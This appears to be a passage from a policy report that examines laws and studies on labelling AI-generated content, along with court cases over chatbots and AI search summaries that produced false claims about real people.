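California's law requires developers to enable watermarking and provenance data, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American legislators. The required disclosures cover images, video and audio but not text, even though the law's definition of a generative system includes systems that generate text. A chatbot company can therefore comply without marking any of the text its chatbot produces. Californians may still get marked text, because Anthropic built a watermark for Europe and applies it worldwide.

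China's rules give platforms the largest role. When a user uploads a file, the platform must check its metadata for a hidden mark and, if it finds one, label the content as generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the label is "possibly generated", and if the platform detects traces of AI, the label is "suspected". These graded labels suit the evidence better than a plain "made with AI", because a metadata mark, a user's declaration and a detector's score are not equally reliable. But pasted text carries no metadata, so for most text posts platforms have to rely on the user's declaration or a detector.

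South Korea's penalty is small, and its grace period delays any fines until at least January 2027. In India, platforms are normally not liable for what their users post, but a platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic video can lose that protection. Losing it could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine, though the risk also gives platforms a reason to label or remove too much.

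### How much content platforms label

Independent researchers have tested labelling mainly by posting AI-made images and videos and checking whether platforms label them. In October 2025 Indicator reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled 169 of 516 test posts, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

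Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with a wider range of generators. They used ten tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them on four platforms. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

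| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is too large to be due to chance, but better labelling may not explain all of it. The tests used different generators, and Indicator found that results also depended on the device used to upload a file. In March, Meta's own website did not seem to attach the industry's standard provenance record to the images it generated, which would have made them harder for Instagram to recognise. Labels can also be easy to miss, because Instagram and YouTube show some of them only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Among the labelled posts Rijsbosch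 and colleagues collected, 40% of those on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube had no label visible in the post itself.

These were easy cases, because nobody had tried to disguise the files and free tools could detect a signal in 15 of the 17 in the September test. The difficulty of telling real pictures from fake ones therefore cannot explain all the failures. Some platforms did not act on signals that were present, and they also removed many of those signals. When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original metadata was gone, though the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools look for had survived. Anyone who saves such a video and posts it elsewhere passes on a file with less of the original evidence of where it came from.

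To find out how platforms label the content people actually see, rather than intact files uploaded by researchers, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 words linked to risks that the DSA covers, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and for five words about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand and classed 75 as deepfakes. Of these, 43 came from the searches for risk-related words, and only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels.

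The 33% is thus based on 43 posts, not on 10,722. With so few posts, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 48%. The researchers also counted a post as generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs carried an AI label. If platforms label polished fakes less often than crude ones, the true rate would be lower than 33%, but if embedded marks let platforms catch fakes that people miss, it could be higher.

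Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often a viewer of such a deepfake could learn from a label that it was fake. For most of the deepfakes on risky subjects, the viewer could not. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers say they did not set out to assess legal compliance, and their figure should also not be read as a compliance rate. The sample included posts from as far back as August 2023, long before Article 50 applied, and many of the people who posted them may have been acting in a personal capacity. The DSA also leaves platforms free to reduce risks in ways other than labelling.

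Deepfakes found by searching for AI-related words carried labels much more often. People who write "madewithai" under a video are hardly trying to fool anyone, and they are presumably more willing to switch on the label or leave the metadata alone. So labels are most common on content whose makers are already open about using AI. This pattern is expected when labelling depends on the poster's cooperation, and automatic labelling has only partly changed it. On Instagram and TikTok, users had added roughly 40% of the labels. In an earlier study of AI-run TikTok accounts, published by the group AI Forensics in August 2025, creators had labelled 30% of posts and TikTok only 1%.

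### The missing audit of text

All of these audits cover images and video, and none measures whether publishers label generated text. Rijsbosch and colleagues list text detection among the subjects for future work. Visokay and colleagues did not count labels in their web study, and most of the pages with generated or edited text probably need none.

Text would be harder to audit than video. A researcher could post generated articles on a platform and wait for a label, but platforms have made few promises to label text, so few labels would be likely to appear. To check publishers, the researcher would have to find articles that a model wrote, that deal with a matter of public interest, that appeared after 2 August 2026 and that no human properly reviewed. A detector would help establish only whether a model wrote them.

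Suppose an authority runs a perfect detector on 1,000 unlabelled news articles and finds that 240 are AI-generated. If editors checked 180 of those, only the other 60 break the law. The authority can't tell which 60 from the articles themselves, so it would have to ask each publisher for evidence of its review. With video, by contrast, an investigator who establishes that an unlabelled clip is a professional's deepfake has most of the evidence needed to prove an offence.

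This makes the text rule more useful against some publishers than others. Regulators can ask a newspaper that claims to review everything for its records, and the newspaper's reputation may suffer if it has none. An anonymous site can ignore the request, so regulators may get further by asking search engines and advertisers to act when a site names no editor, which anyone can check without knowing who or what wrote the text.

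### The objection from free speech

Labelling laws raise a constitutional problem in the United States because they compel speech. According to LawAI, more than half of the states have passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked the laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that laws so broad could deter parody and satire, which the First Amendment protects.

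The Californian case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, shows how a label can itself be a burden. Christopher Kohls had parodied a campaign advertisement using an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. A 2024 state law allowed such parodies only with a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any others in the video. The judge found that the disclaimer would fill Kohls's screen and obscure his message. In the same preliminary ruling, the judge left in force a milder requirement for a spoken notice in audio recordings.

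Defenders of labelling reply that disclosure burdens speech less than a ban does, since people can still say whatever they like. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument for political advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), when it struck down limits on corporate spending in elections but upheld the rule that political advertisements must name their sponsor. It has also allowed states to require plain factual information in commercial advertising, under a lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985). But in *McIntyre* (1995) it protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, and held that writers may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

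A short notice that a model wrote a text reveals less than a signature, so it should be easier to defend than the rule in *McIntyre*. An American state could probably require such a notice on a generated product review, where the seller is speaking commercially and the fact disclosed is not in dispute, but it would have more trouble requiring one on a generated essay about immigration. The EU's rule for text covers matters of public interest but not most advertising copy, which is nearly the reverse of what American courts would most readily accept. Requiring providers to embed a mark avoids part of the problem because the mark doesn't change what the reader sees, and a court might treat the requirement more like a rule about product design.

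Mistaken labels also harm speech. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's warnings on videos about COVID-19, in which 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but had a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none. Wrongly labelling an article as machine-written could harm its author in much the same way as a detector's false positive, and a platform may then show the article to fewer people. Sekwenz therefore argues that people need an explanation and a way to appeal. YouTube partly meets this need by letting creators remove a label that its internal detection system has applied, but not one based on more reliable evidence, such as a signed record in the file.

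## What labels do to readers and to people who post

A label on generated text could make a reader realise that a machine wrote the text, find it less believable, be less persuaded by it, or be less likely to share it. Only the first effect follows directly from reading the label. The other three depend on what the reader thinks a machine's involvement implies, and it may imply very little. For example, knowing that a model wrote an argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't help a reader judge whether the medicines would be cheaper.

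### Knowing the author and still being persuaded

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans that separated these effects. Each participant read a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A model had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

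Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. But the label made almost no difference to how much the messages persuaded them. The messages changed participants' views by 9.74 points on average, and the estimated effect of the AI label, compared with no label, was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they meant to share it.

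At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the message's persuasive effect. The experiment therefore rules out the label halving persuasion but not slightly weakening it, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that small effects can matter across a whole electorate. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust of AI, and few real labels describe the model so favorably.

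A blunt warning that something is fabricated has more effect, but much of the fabrication's influence remains. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the second of their three experiments, 86.5% of those who saw it without a warning judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake. In a control group, where background noise covered the confession, 10.4% did. The warning removed about half of the video's effect, although each group had fewer than 50 people.

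Some of the remaining influence came from people who accepted the warning. Across the three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, roughly half of those who knew the video was fake still relied on it to judge guilt. That share may be lower outside a laboratory. The official was fictional, so participants had little other information and may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

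### A discount on true and false text alike

The best evidence on how a label affects belief in a news article comes from Britain. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed 3,861 adults in mid-2024. They used a probability sample, in which everyone in the target population has a known chance of selection. Most experiments on labels instead use volunteers from online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

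The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income. General concern about misinformation did not change significantly. Neither did support for the policy, so the British result on persuasion agrees with the American one.

Unfamiliarity with AI may explain part of the discount. Wang and colleagues gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the label had much less effect on them. Based on the reported figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT weekly at the time, so the discount could well be smaller now that chatbots are common.

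Trusting labelled text less helps readers only if that text is less reliable than the rest. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the first in 2023. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false, in either the original wording or a version by ChatGPT. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how willing they were to share them. An "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it.

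If readers rated true headlines 60 out of 100 on average and false ones 40, putting the label on everything would lower the averages to about 57 and 37. Readers would be slightly more sceptical of both but no better at telling them apart. Without labels, Altay and Gilardi's participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human originals.

The second experiment tested why the label made people sceptical. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only polished the wording or had written a first draft. It remained when the researchers said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or gave no explanation. People evidently take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. Under the EU's rule for text, that is often a fair guess, since articles that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility for need no label. But a newspaper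 that labels its reviewed articles out of caution will probably lose as much credibility from the label as a site that checks nothing.

Other experiments differ on the size and even the direction of the effect on belief. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-generated images made readers less likely to believe and share the political posts they appeared in, even when the posts were true. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labels on political images changed beliefs about who made the image but not about whether it was truthful. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which a label made false scientific claims more credible and correct ones less so. That would be the worst outcome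 for a labelling law, but it is an outlier among these results.

### What readers conclude from a missing label

When some items carry labels, readers may assume the rest are human-made, or even true. Psychologists first measured this with fact-checkers' warnings and called it the implied truth effect. In a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. This increase in belief was about a third as large as the decrease for the headlines with warnings.

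Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same pattern with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. Participants rated whether each pictured event had happened. On a scale from 0 to 100, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 9 points, while seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 1.9 points.

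The increase in belief in unlabelled fakes matters more when platforms miss many of them. Suppose a platform labels 33 of 100 fake images, about the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found labelled among deepfakes on risky subjects. The labels reduce belief in those 33 by 9.1 points each, or 300 points in total, but belief in the other 67 rises by 1.9 points each, or 127 in total. The net reduction is 173 points, or 1.7 per fake, so the side effect cancels about two-fifths of the benefit. If the platform labelled less than about 17% of the fakes, people would believe them more on average than they did without labels.

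| Share of fakes labelled | Average change in belief per fake | The same, using the estimate for unlabelled fakes only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 points | +0.1 points |
| 33% | −1.7 points | −2.3 points |
| 61% (the platforms' rate on test uploads) | −4.8 points | −5.1 points |
| 100% | −9.1 points | −9.1 points |

The last column is there because the 1.9 points are an average over real and fake images. Real photographs gained 2.4 points and unlabelled fakes gained 1.1, though the gain for fakes could be due to chance. If most of the extra trust goes to real photographs, the side effect is partly a benefit, because people who had grown suspicious of genuine news pictures would believe them a little more. The calculation also assumes that the side effect is the same size at every level of coverage, but the experiment tested only one level. Readers might rely more on a missing label if they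 knew that platforms caught nearly all fakes.

The evidence on whether partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic is mixed, but leans towards a small effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports this effect, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found only limited evidence of it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people and found a more worrying effect. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, but made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs. Labelling more AI images would not have prevented this, because those posts contained no AI images.

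General warnings can instead make readers doubt genuine material. In the same experiment with the fictional official, Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants only that deepfakes exist, then showed them a genuine recording of the confession. These participants were less sure of his guilt than people who had seen no warning, though they were not significantly more likely to think the recording was fake. A platform that posts a general notice about AI may therefore protect readers from some fakes but also make them doubt real evidence.

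The figures above for AI labels come from posts with images, and the side effect may differ for text. A reader can infer less from a missing label on text than from one on an image. An unlabelled news article in the EU may have been written by a journalist, generated and then checked by an editor, or generated and published in breach of the law. Even if every publisher obeyed the law, a reader who took a missing label as a sign of human writing would often be wrong.

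### Fewer likes and a reason to stay silent

Labels also affect the people who post. In studies that Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer published in March 2026, people engaged less with the same social media content when it had an AI label. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, engagement fell substantially for fully generated posts and significantly less for posts that a person had made and AI had improved. The drop was largest for emotional posts.

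*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) combined eight experiments with data from TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that the TikTok posts that disclosed AI received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts, and about 7% less engagement overall. Differences between people who disclose and people who don't could explain the TikTok result, but the experiments also found a fall.

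Other experiments give less reason to expect labels to change engagement. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label did not change people's intention to share, and Sanderson and colleagues found no effect on intended engagement with political images. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, found that people saw more detailed labels as more transparent, but the added detail did not change engagement. Intentions in a survey are weaker evidence than likes on a real platform, but the TikTok figures concern videos, and readers may treat a news article differently from a post by someone they follow.

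AI-generated videos can still reach an audience when they are labelled. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an audit for AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI-generated imagery, and around half of those disclosed it. The audit cannot show how high the labelled videos would have ranked without their labels. Some disclosures were deep in a list of hashtags that viewers could see only by expanding the description, and a label that nobody notices is unlikely to reduce the number of likes a video gets.

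Even a small fall in readership gives posters a reason to leave labels off. The content farm in the first section earns $2,000 a year from 10,000 articles. If labelling them all drove away 7% of its readers, it would lose $140. It would still make a profit and could keep publishing, but it would earn more without the labels. Under the AI Act, the largest fine for a small firm is 3% of turnover, here $60. Even if regulators were certain to catch it, the farm would lose less from one maximum fine than from labelling its articles. The same is true of any small publisher of purely generated articles whose revenue would fall by more than 3% if it labelled them.

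That calculation treats a loss of likes as an equal loss of readers, and it may exaggerate what an anonymous site would lose. Carney and colleagues attribute the fall in likes to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, partly because people assume that the creator made less effort. They found no sign that doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI caused it. A content farm has no such connection to lose, so honest labelling may mainly hurt people whom readers already know and trust.

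Posters who disclose AI use can reduce the damage by describing the work they put in, since disclosures that signalled more effort did less harm in Carney and colleagues' experiments. But anyone can claim to have worked hard on a text. Automatic labels are a stronger solution because the poster doesn't decide whether to apply them, but they require a mark that survives or a detector that works. A platform that earns money from engagement also has some reason to make its labels hard to notice.

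### Labels about process and labels about harm

Labels such as "AI-generated" describe how content was made, while labels such as "misleading" or "false" warn of harm. Warnings of harm generally reduce belief at least as much as labels about process do. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several wordings on posts with AI-generated images. Across all wordings, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, and reduced willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that "AI-generated" alone lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27.

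Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such gap. Their "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and their "Misleading" label by 0.28. They suggest that people treat any label as a general signal for caution, whatever it means. The similar wording may also have contributed, because both labels stated that the post contained AI-generated media and the second added only that it might be misleading. A definite verdict makes a clearer difference. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, "False" lowered ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times as much as "AI-generated".

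Altay and Gilardi therefore recommend labelling false AI content as false. This lowers trust in false articles without lowering it in true ones, but someone has to check the claim first, which takes far longer than generating it. By contrast, a platform can apply a process label automatically if it finds a machine-readable mark. Mistaken warnings can also do harm, for example by helping a corrupt politician. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their deepfake warning on the genuine recording of the official, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the recording fell from 90% to 66%. In their third experiment, which used a different video, the share fell only from 83% to 79%.

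Neither kind of label suits every harm. One image in the German experiment showed the activist Greta Thunberg holding a protest sign on which someone had changed the words. "Misleading" described this edited photograph well, but "AI-generated" would not have. Filler articles, by contrast, may be accurate, so a warning of harm would be false, but a process label could help readers who would rather skip them.

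A platform could put automatic process labels on everything it recognises and warnings on the few items that a fact-checker has examined. Most false items would then have no warning, which would bring back the implied truth effect. In the 2020 experiments on fact-checks, adding a "Verified" label to some headlines removed the undeserved trust in unmarked ones, and Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" label for the same purpose. That might work for photographs, which a camera can sign. For text, the label would usually rest on the writer's word, so a content farm could easily put it on generated articles.

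## Who pays when generated text does harm

Labels do little for someone defamed by a false article. Liability can help by making someone pay for the damage or stop repeating the claim. It also discourages harmful publication by raising q·L, the expected penalty in the publishing condition. How well liability works depends largely on whether the party that pays could have prevented the harm.

### Putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm

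In the economic theory of liability, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. Guido Calabresi, the American legal scholar who developed the idea around 1970, called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose a generated article about a councillor has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a false accusation that would cost the councillor $50,000. The expected harm is $50. If an editor can check the article for $20 and catch nine in ten such errors, the check prevents $45 of expected harm. Making the publisher liable for the harm gives it a financial reason to pay for a check that it could otherwise save $20 by skipping.

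Courts sometimes use similar reasoning to decide whether somebody was negligent. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if

**B < p·H**

where B is the cost of a precaution, p is the probability of harm without it, and H is the size of the harm. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, recommends the marginal version for chatbots, which compares the cost of each extra precaution with the extra harm it prevents. A second $20 check that caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would prevent only $4.50 of harm, so a publisher that skipped it would not be negligent.

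The incentive disappears if the publisher has little to lose. If the site's owner has only $5,000, the councillor can collect no more than that, and the owner's expected loss from not checking is $5. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. The expected loss is also $5 for a rich publisher if only one victim in ten sues. For the owner of an anonymous site abroad, it may be close to nothing, because the councillor would have to pay lawyers just to find out who owns the site.

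Liability also works badly when many people each lose very little. The filler article in the first section wasted only 0.3 seconds of each reader's time. Nobody would sue over that, and if the article is accurate, there is no legal claim.

Since the person most to blame is often out of reach, victims and lawmakers look for somebody else who could have prevented the harm.

| Possible payer | What it can prevent | What limits it |
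|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | False claims that the model repeats to many users, especially after a complaint | It cannot check every answer, and seldom knows how a user will use one |
| Seller of a writing tool | Bulk use of features that suit deception | It does not know whether a customer's review is true |
| Deployer | Publication of text that nobody has checked | It may be anonymous, abroad or penniless |
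| Platform | Further spread of a text after a complaint | It did not write the text and may be unable to judge it |

A deployer that publishes a false text is usually liable as if a person had written it, and courts have fined lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations. The provider's liability is less settled. The clearest disputes concern services such as Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. Google makes the model, runs it and shows the result to the public, so there is no separate deployer to hold liable.

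### False statements about real people

In the United States, a private person who sues over a false statement must normally prove that the publisher was at least careless. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model has no state of mind that a court could examine, so the plaintiff needs evidence about the people who run it.

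Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint in an unrelated case. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

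In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation suit by Walters, a radio host, over a false claim ChatGPT had made about him. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that disclaimers had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and that the journalist who received the claim admitted he had not believed it. The judge also found that Walters, as a public figure, could not have proved actual malice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025).

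Walters could point to little harm because the text had only one reader, who was sceptical. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim. PPC Land reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled their contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. If the courts treat the company as a private figure, it will not have to prove actual malice.

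So far the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google wanted a federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. No court appears to have ruled on the substance since.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between August and October 2025. They include an invented assault conviction and invented rape accusations. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had not argued that the statements were true.

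The ruling settles little about AI, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that a model's output can be defamatory. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a number that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he could not rely on the AI's figures while claiming that it habitually makes things up. Adams did not reject the number, because it might be right, but Starbuck will need better evidence later.

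Google relied on the Walters decision and its own disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including about the warnings users saw, whereas nobody had yet established what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. The disclaimers could still help Google at a later stage.

Starbuck's most promising evidence is probably two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements were made. If the letters identified the false claims, and the responsible employees could have stopped them but chose not to, their inaction could amount to actual malice. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, makes a similar argument in Illinois. His complaint alleges that an AI Overview described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for three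 murders, and that Google apologised privately. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September and that Keene amended his complaint in October.

No company can verify in advance everything its model might say about every living person, but once someone complains that a specific claim is false, the company can investigate it. Correcting the claim may still be difficult, because the model can produce a different error next time. Keene alleges that the life sentence reappeared in June 2026, and that later overviews called him a gun dealer and a drug kingpin.

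These cases have set few precedents. Reason's *Large Libel Models* counts at least nine American lawsuits of this kind, and the law firm Haynes Boone reports that most of the few it knows of have settled or are still in progress. Starbuck settled a separate dispute with Meta in August 2025 and then advised the company on AI bias. A court sent another plaintiff's $25 million suit against Microsoft to private arbitration. Settlements and arbitration may compensate victims, but other companies learn little from them about what the law requires.

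### The Munich injunction

A German court has gone further than any of the American courts. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" got an AI Overview that began with "yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and frequent name changes. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview's top source was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publisher.

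The publisher and a related company complained in early February, first by email and then through Google's online form. A similar overview was still appearing eight days after their first complaint. On 28 May the court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier ruled that a search engine has to act only when it learns of an obvious violation of someone's rights, because it can't vet the whole web and people need search engines to use the internet. The Munich judges held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews. The overview had answered the question in its own words, with its own structure and advice, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting their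 owners, and people can use the internet without AI Overviews.

The judges also considered the victims. The publisher could not sue the linked sites, because those sites had not made the false claims. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that takes some research to disprove.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every source themselves. The overview carried the heading "AI Overview" but no warning in its text that it might be wrong. A prominent warning might have changed the analysis, although the judges' reasoning suggests it would not have helped Google much.

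Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to the Reuters report *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026). No decision on an appeal appears to have followed yet.

The results in Georgia and Munich conflict less than they seem to. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted Google to stop, and German law allows an injunction without proof of fault. But an injunction gives a provider less reason to prevent the first error than damages would. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine only if it repeats the claims. The ruling awarded the publishers nothing for any customers they had already lost.

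The courts disagree about disclaimers, and the Munich view fits the theory of liability better. A disclaimer costs a provider almost nothing and leaves the number of errors unchanged. It reduces harm only if it makes readers believe false statements less, and the AI label in Wang and colleagues' British experiment had only a small effect on belief. If a disclaimer always protected the provider, the provider would have little reason to fix an error that most readers still believed. The situation is different when a reader demonstrably disbelieved the claim, as the journalist in Georgia did, because showing the claim to that reader did the victim little harm.

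### Section 230 and generated text

American companies have another possible defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under this law, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. Reason explains that if a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible and Meta is not. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. For generated text, the defence therefore depends on whether the company behind the model helped to create the text.

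Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, believes it does not protect a chatbot's output. Some defenders of AI companies reply that a model only remixes what people have already written. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that this defense should fail when the chatbot invented the false claim. It cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also build sentences from words they already know and are still liable for defamation.

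The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 can cover generative AI, and compares a content-neutral system to a pipe that carries posts. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for recommending terrorist content to its users. The comparison is weak for a chatbot that invents a criminal record, because Twitter's users had written the posts in *Taamneh*. The Court also decided the case under an anti-terrorism law, without ruling on Section 230.

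*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two decisions that the same federal judge in California issued on 24 March 2026. They suggest when a platform may lose the protection of Section 230. Both concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithm had amplified the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case because the scammers alone had written the false content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated some of the false text. The judge held that Meta had created this text, although the scammers had supplied the idea, and refused to apply Section 230.

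The judge still dismissed *Bouck* in June because, if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, a federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. The March ruling on Section 230 came early in *Bouck* and does not bind other courts.

Fortune (2025) reported that no court had definitively settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI. More recent cases suggest that courts have become less willing to apply it to generative AI early in a lawsuit, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Companies also seem to doubt that it would help them. Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissing the Starbuck case, and Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not used it in a case that Fortune covered.

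If courts follow the two Meta cases, a provider can be liable for what its own model makes up, but Section 230 still protects a search engine that ranks a content farm's false articles. An American councillor would then have to pursue the farm, which is difficult. In the EU, a hosting service that learns of illegal content must remove it promptly or risk liability, so a councillor there could at least complain to the article's host without first finding out who wrote it.

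### Fake reviews and the tools that write them

Someone who buys a bad toaster because of a fake review may lose $30, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. The United States therefore relies largely on a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or have never used the product. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the review, so the FTC can enforce it without having to detect AI-generated text.

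The FTC can seek civil penalties of about $53,000 per violation from businesses that knew or should have known that a review was fake. If a fake review brings a seller $20 in extra profit, the expected penalty outweighs the gain if the chance of being caught exceeds about one in 2,650. That is enough to deter a seller who can pay and is within the FTC's reach, but sellers abroad who can open a new account under another name have less to fear.

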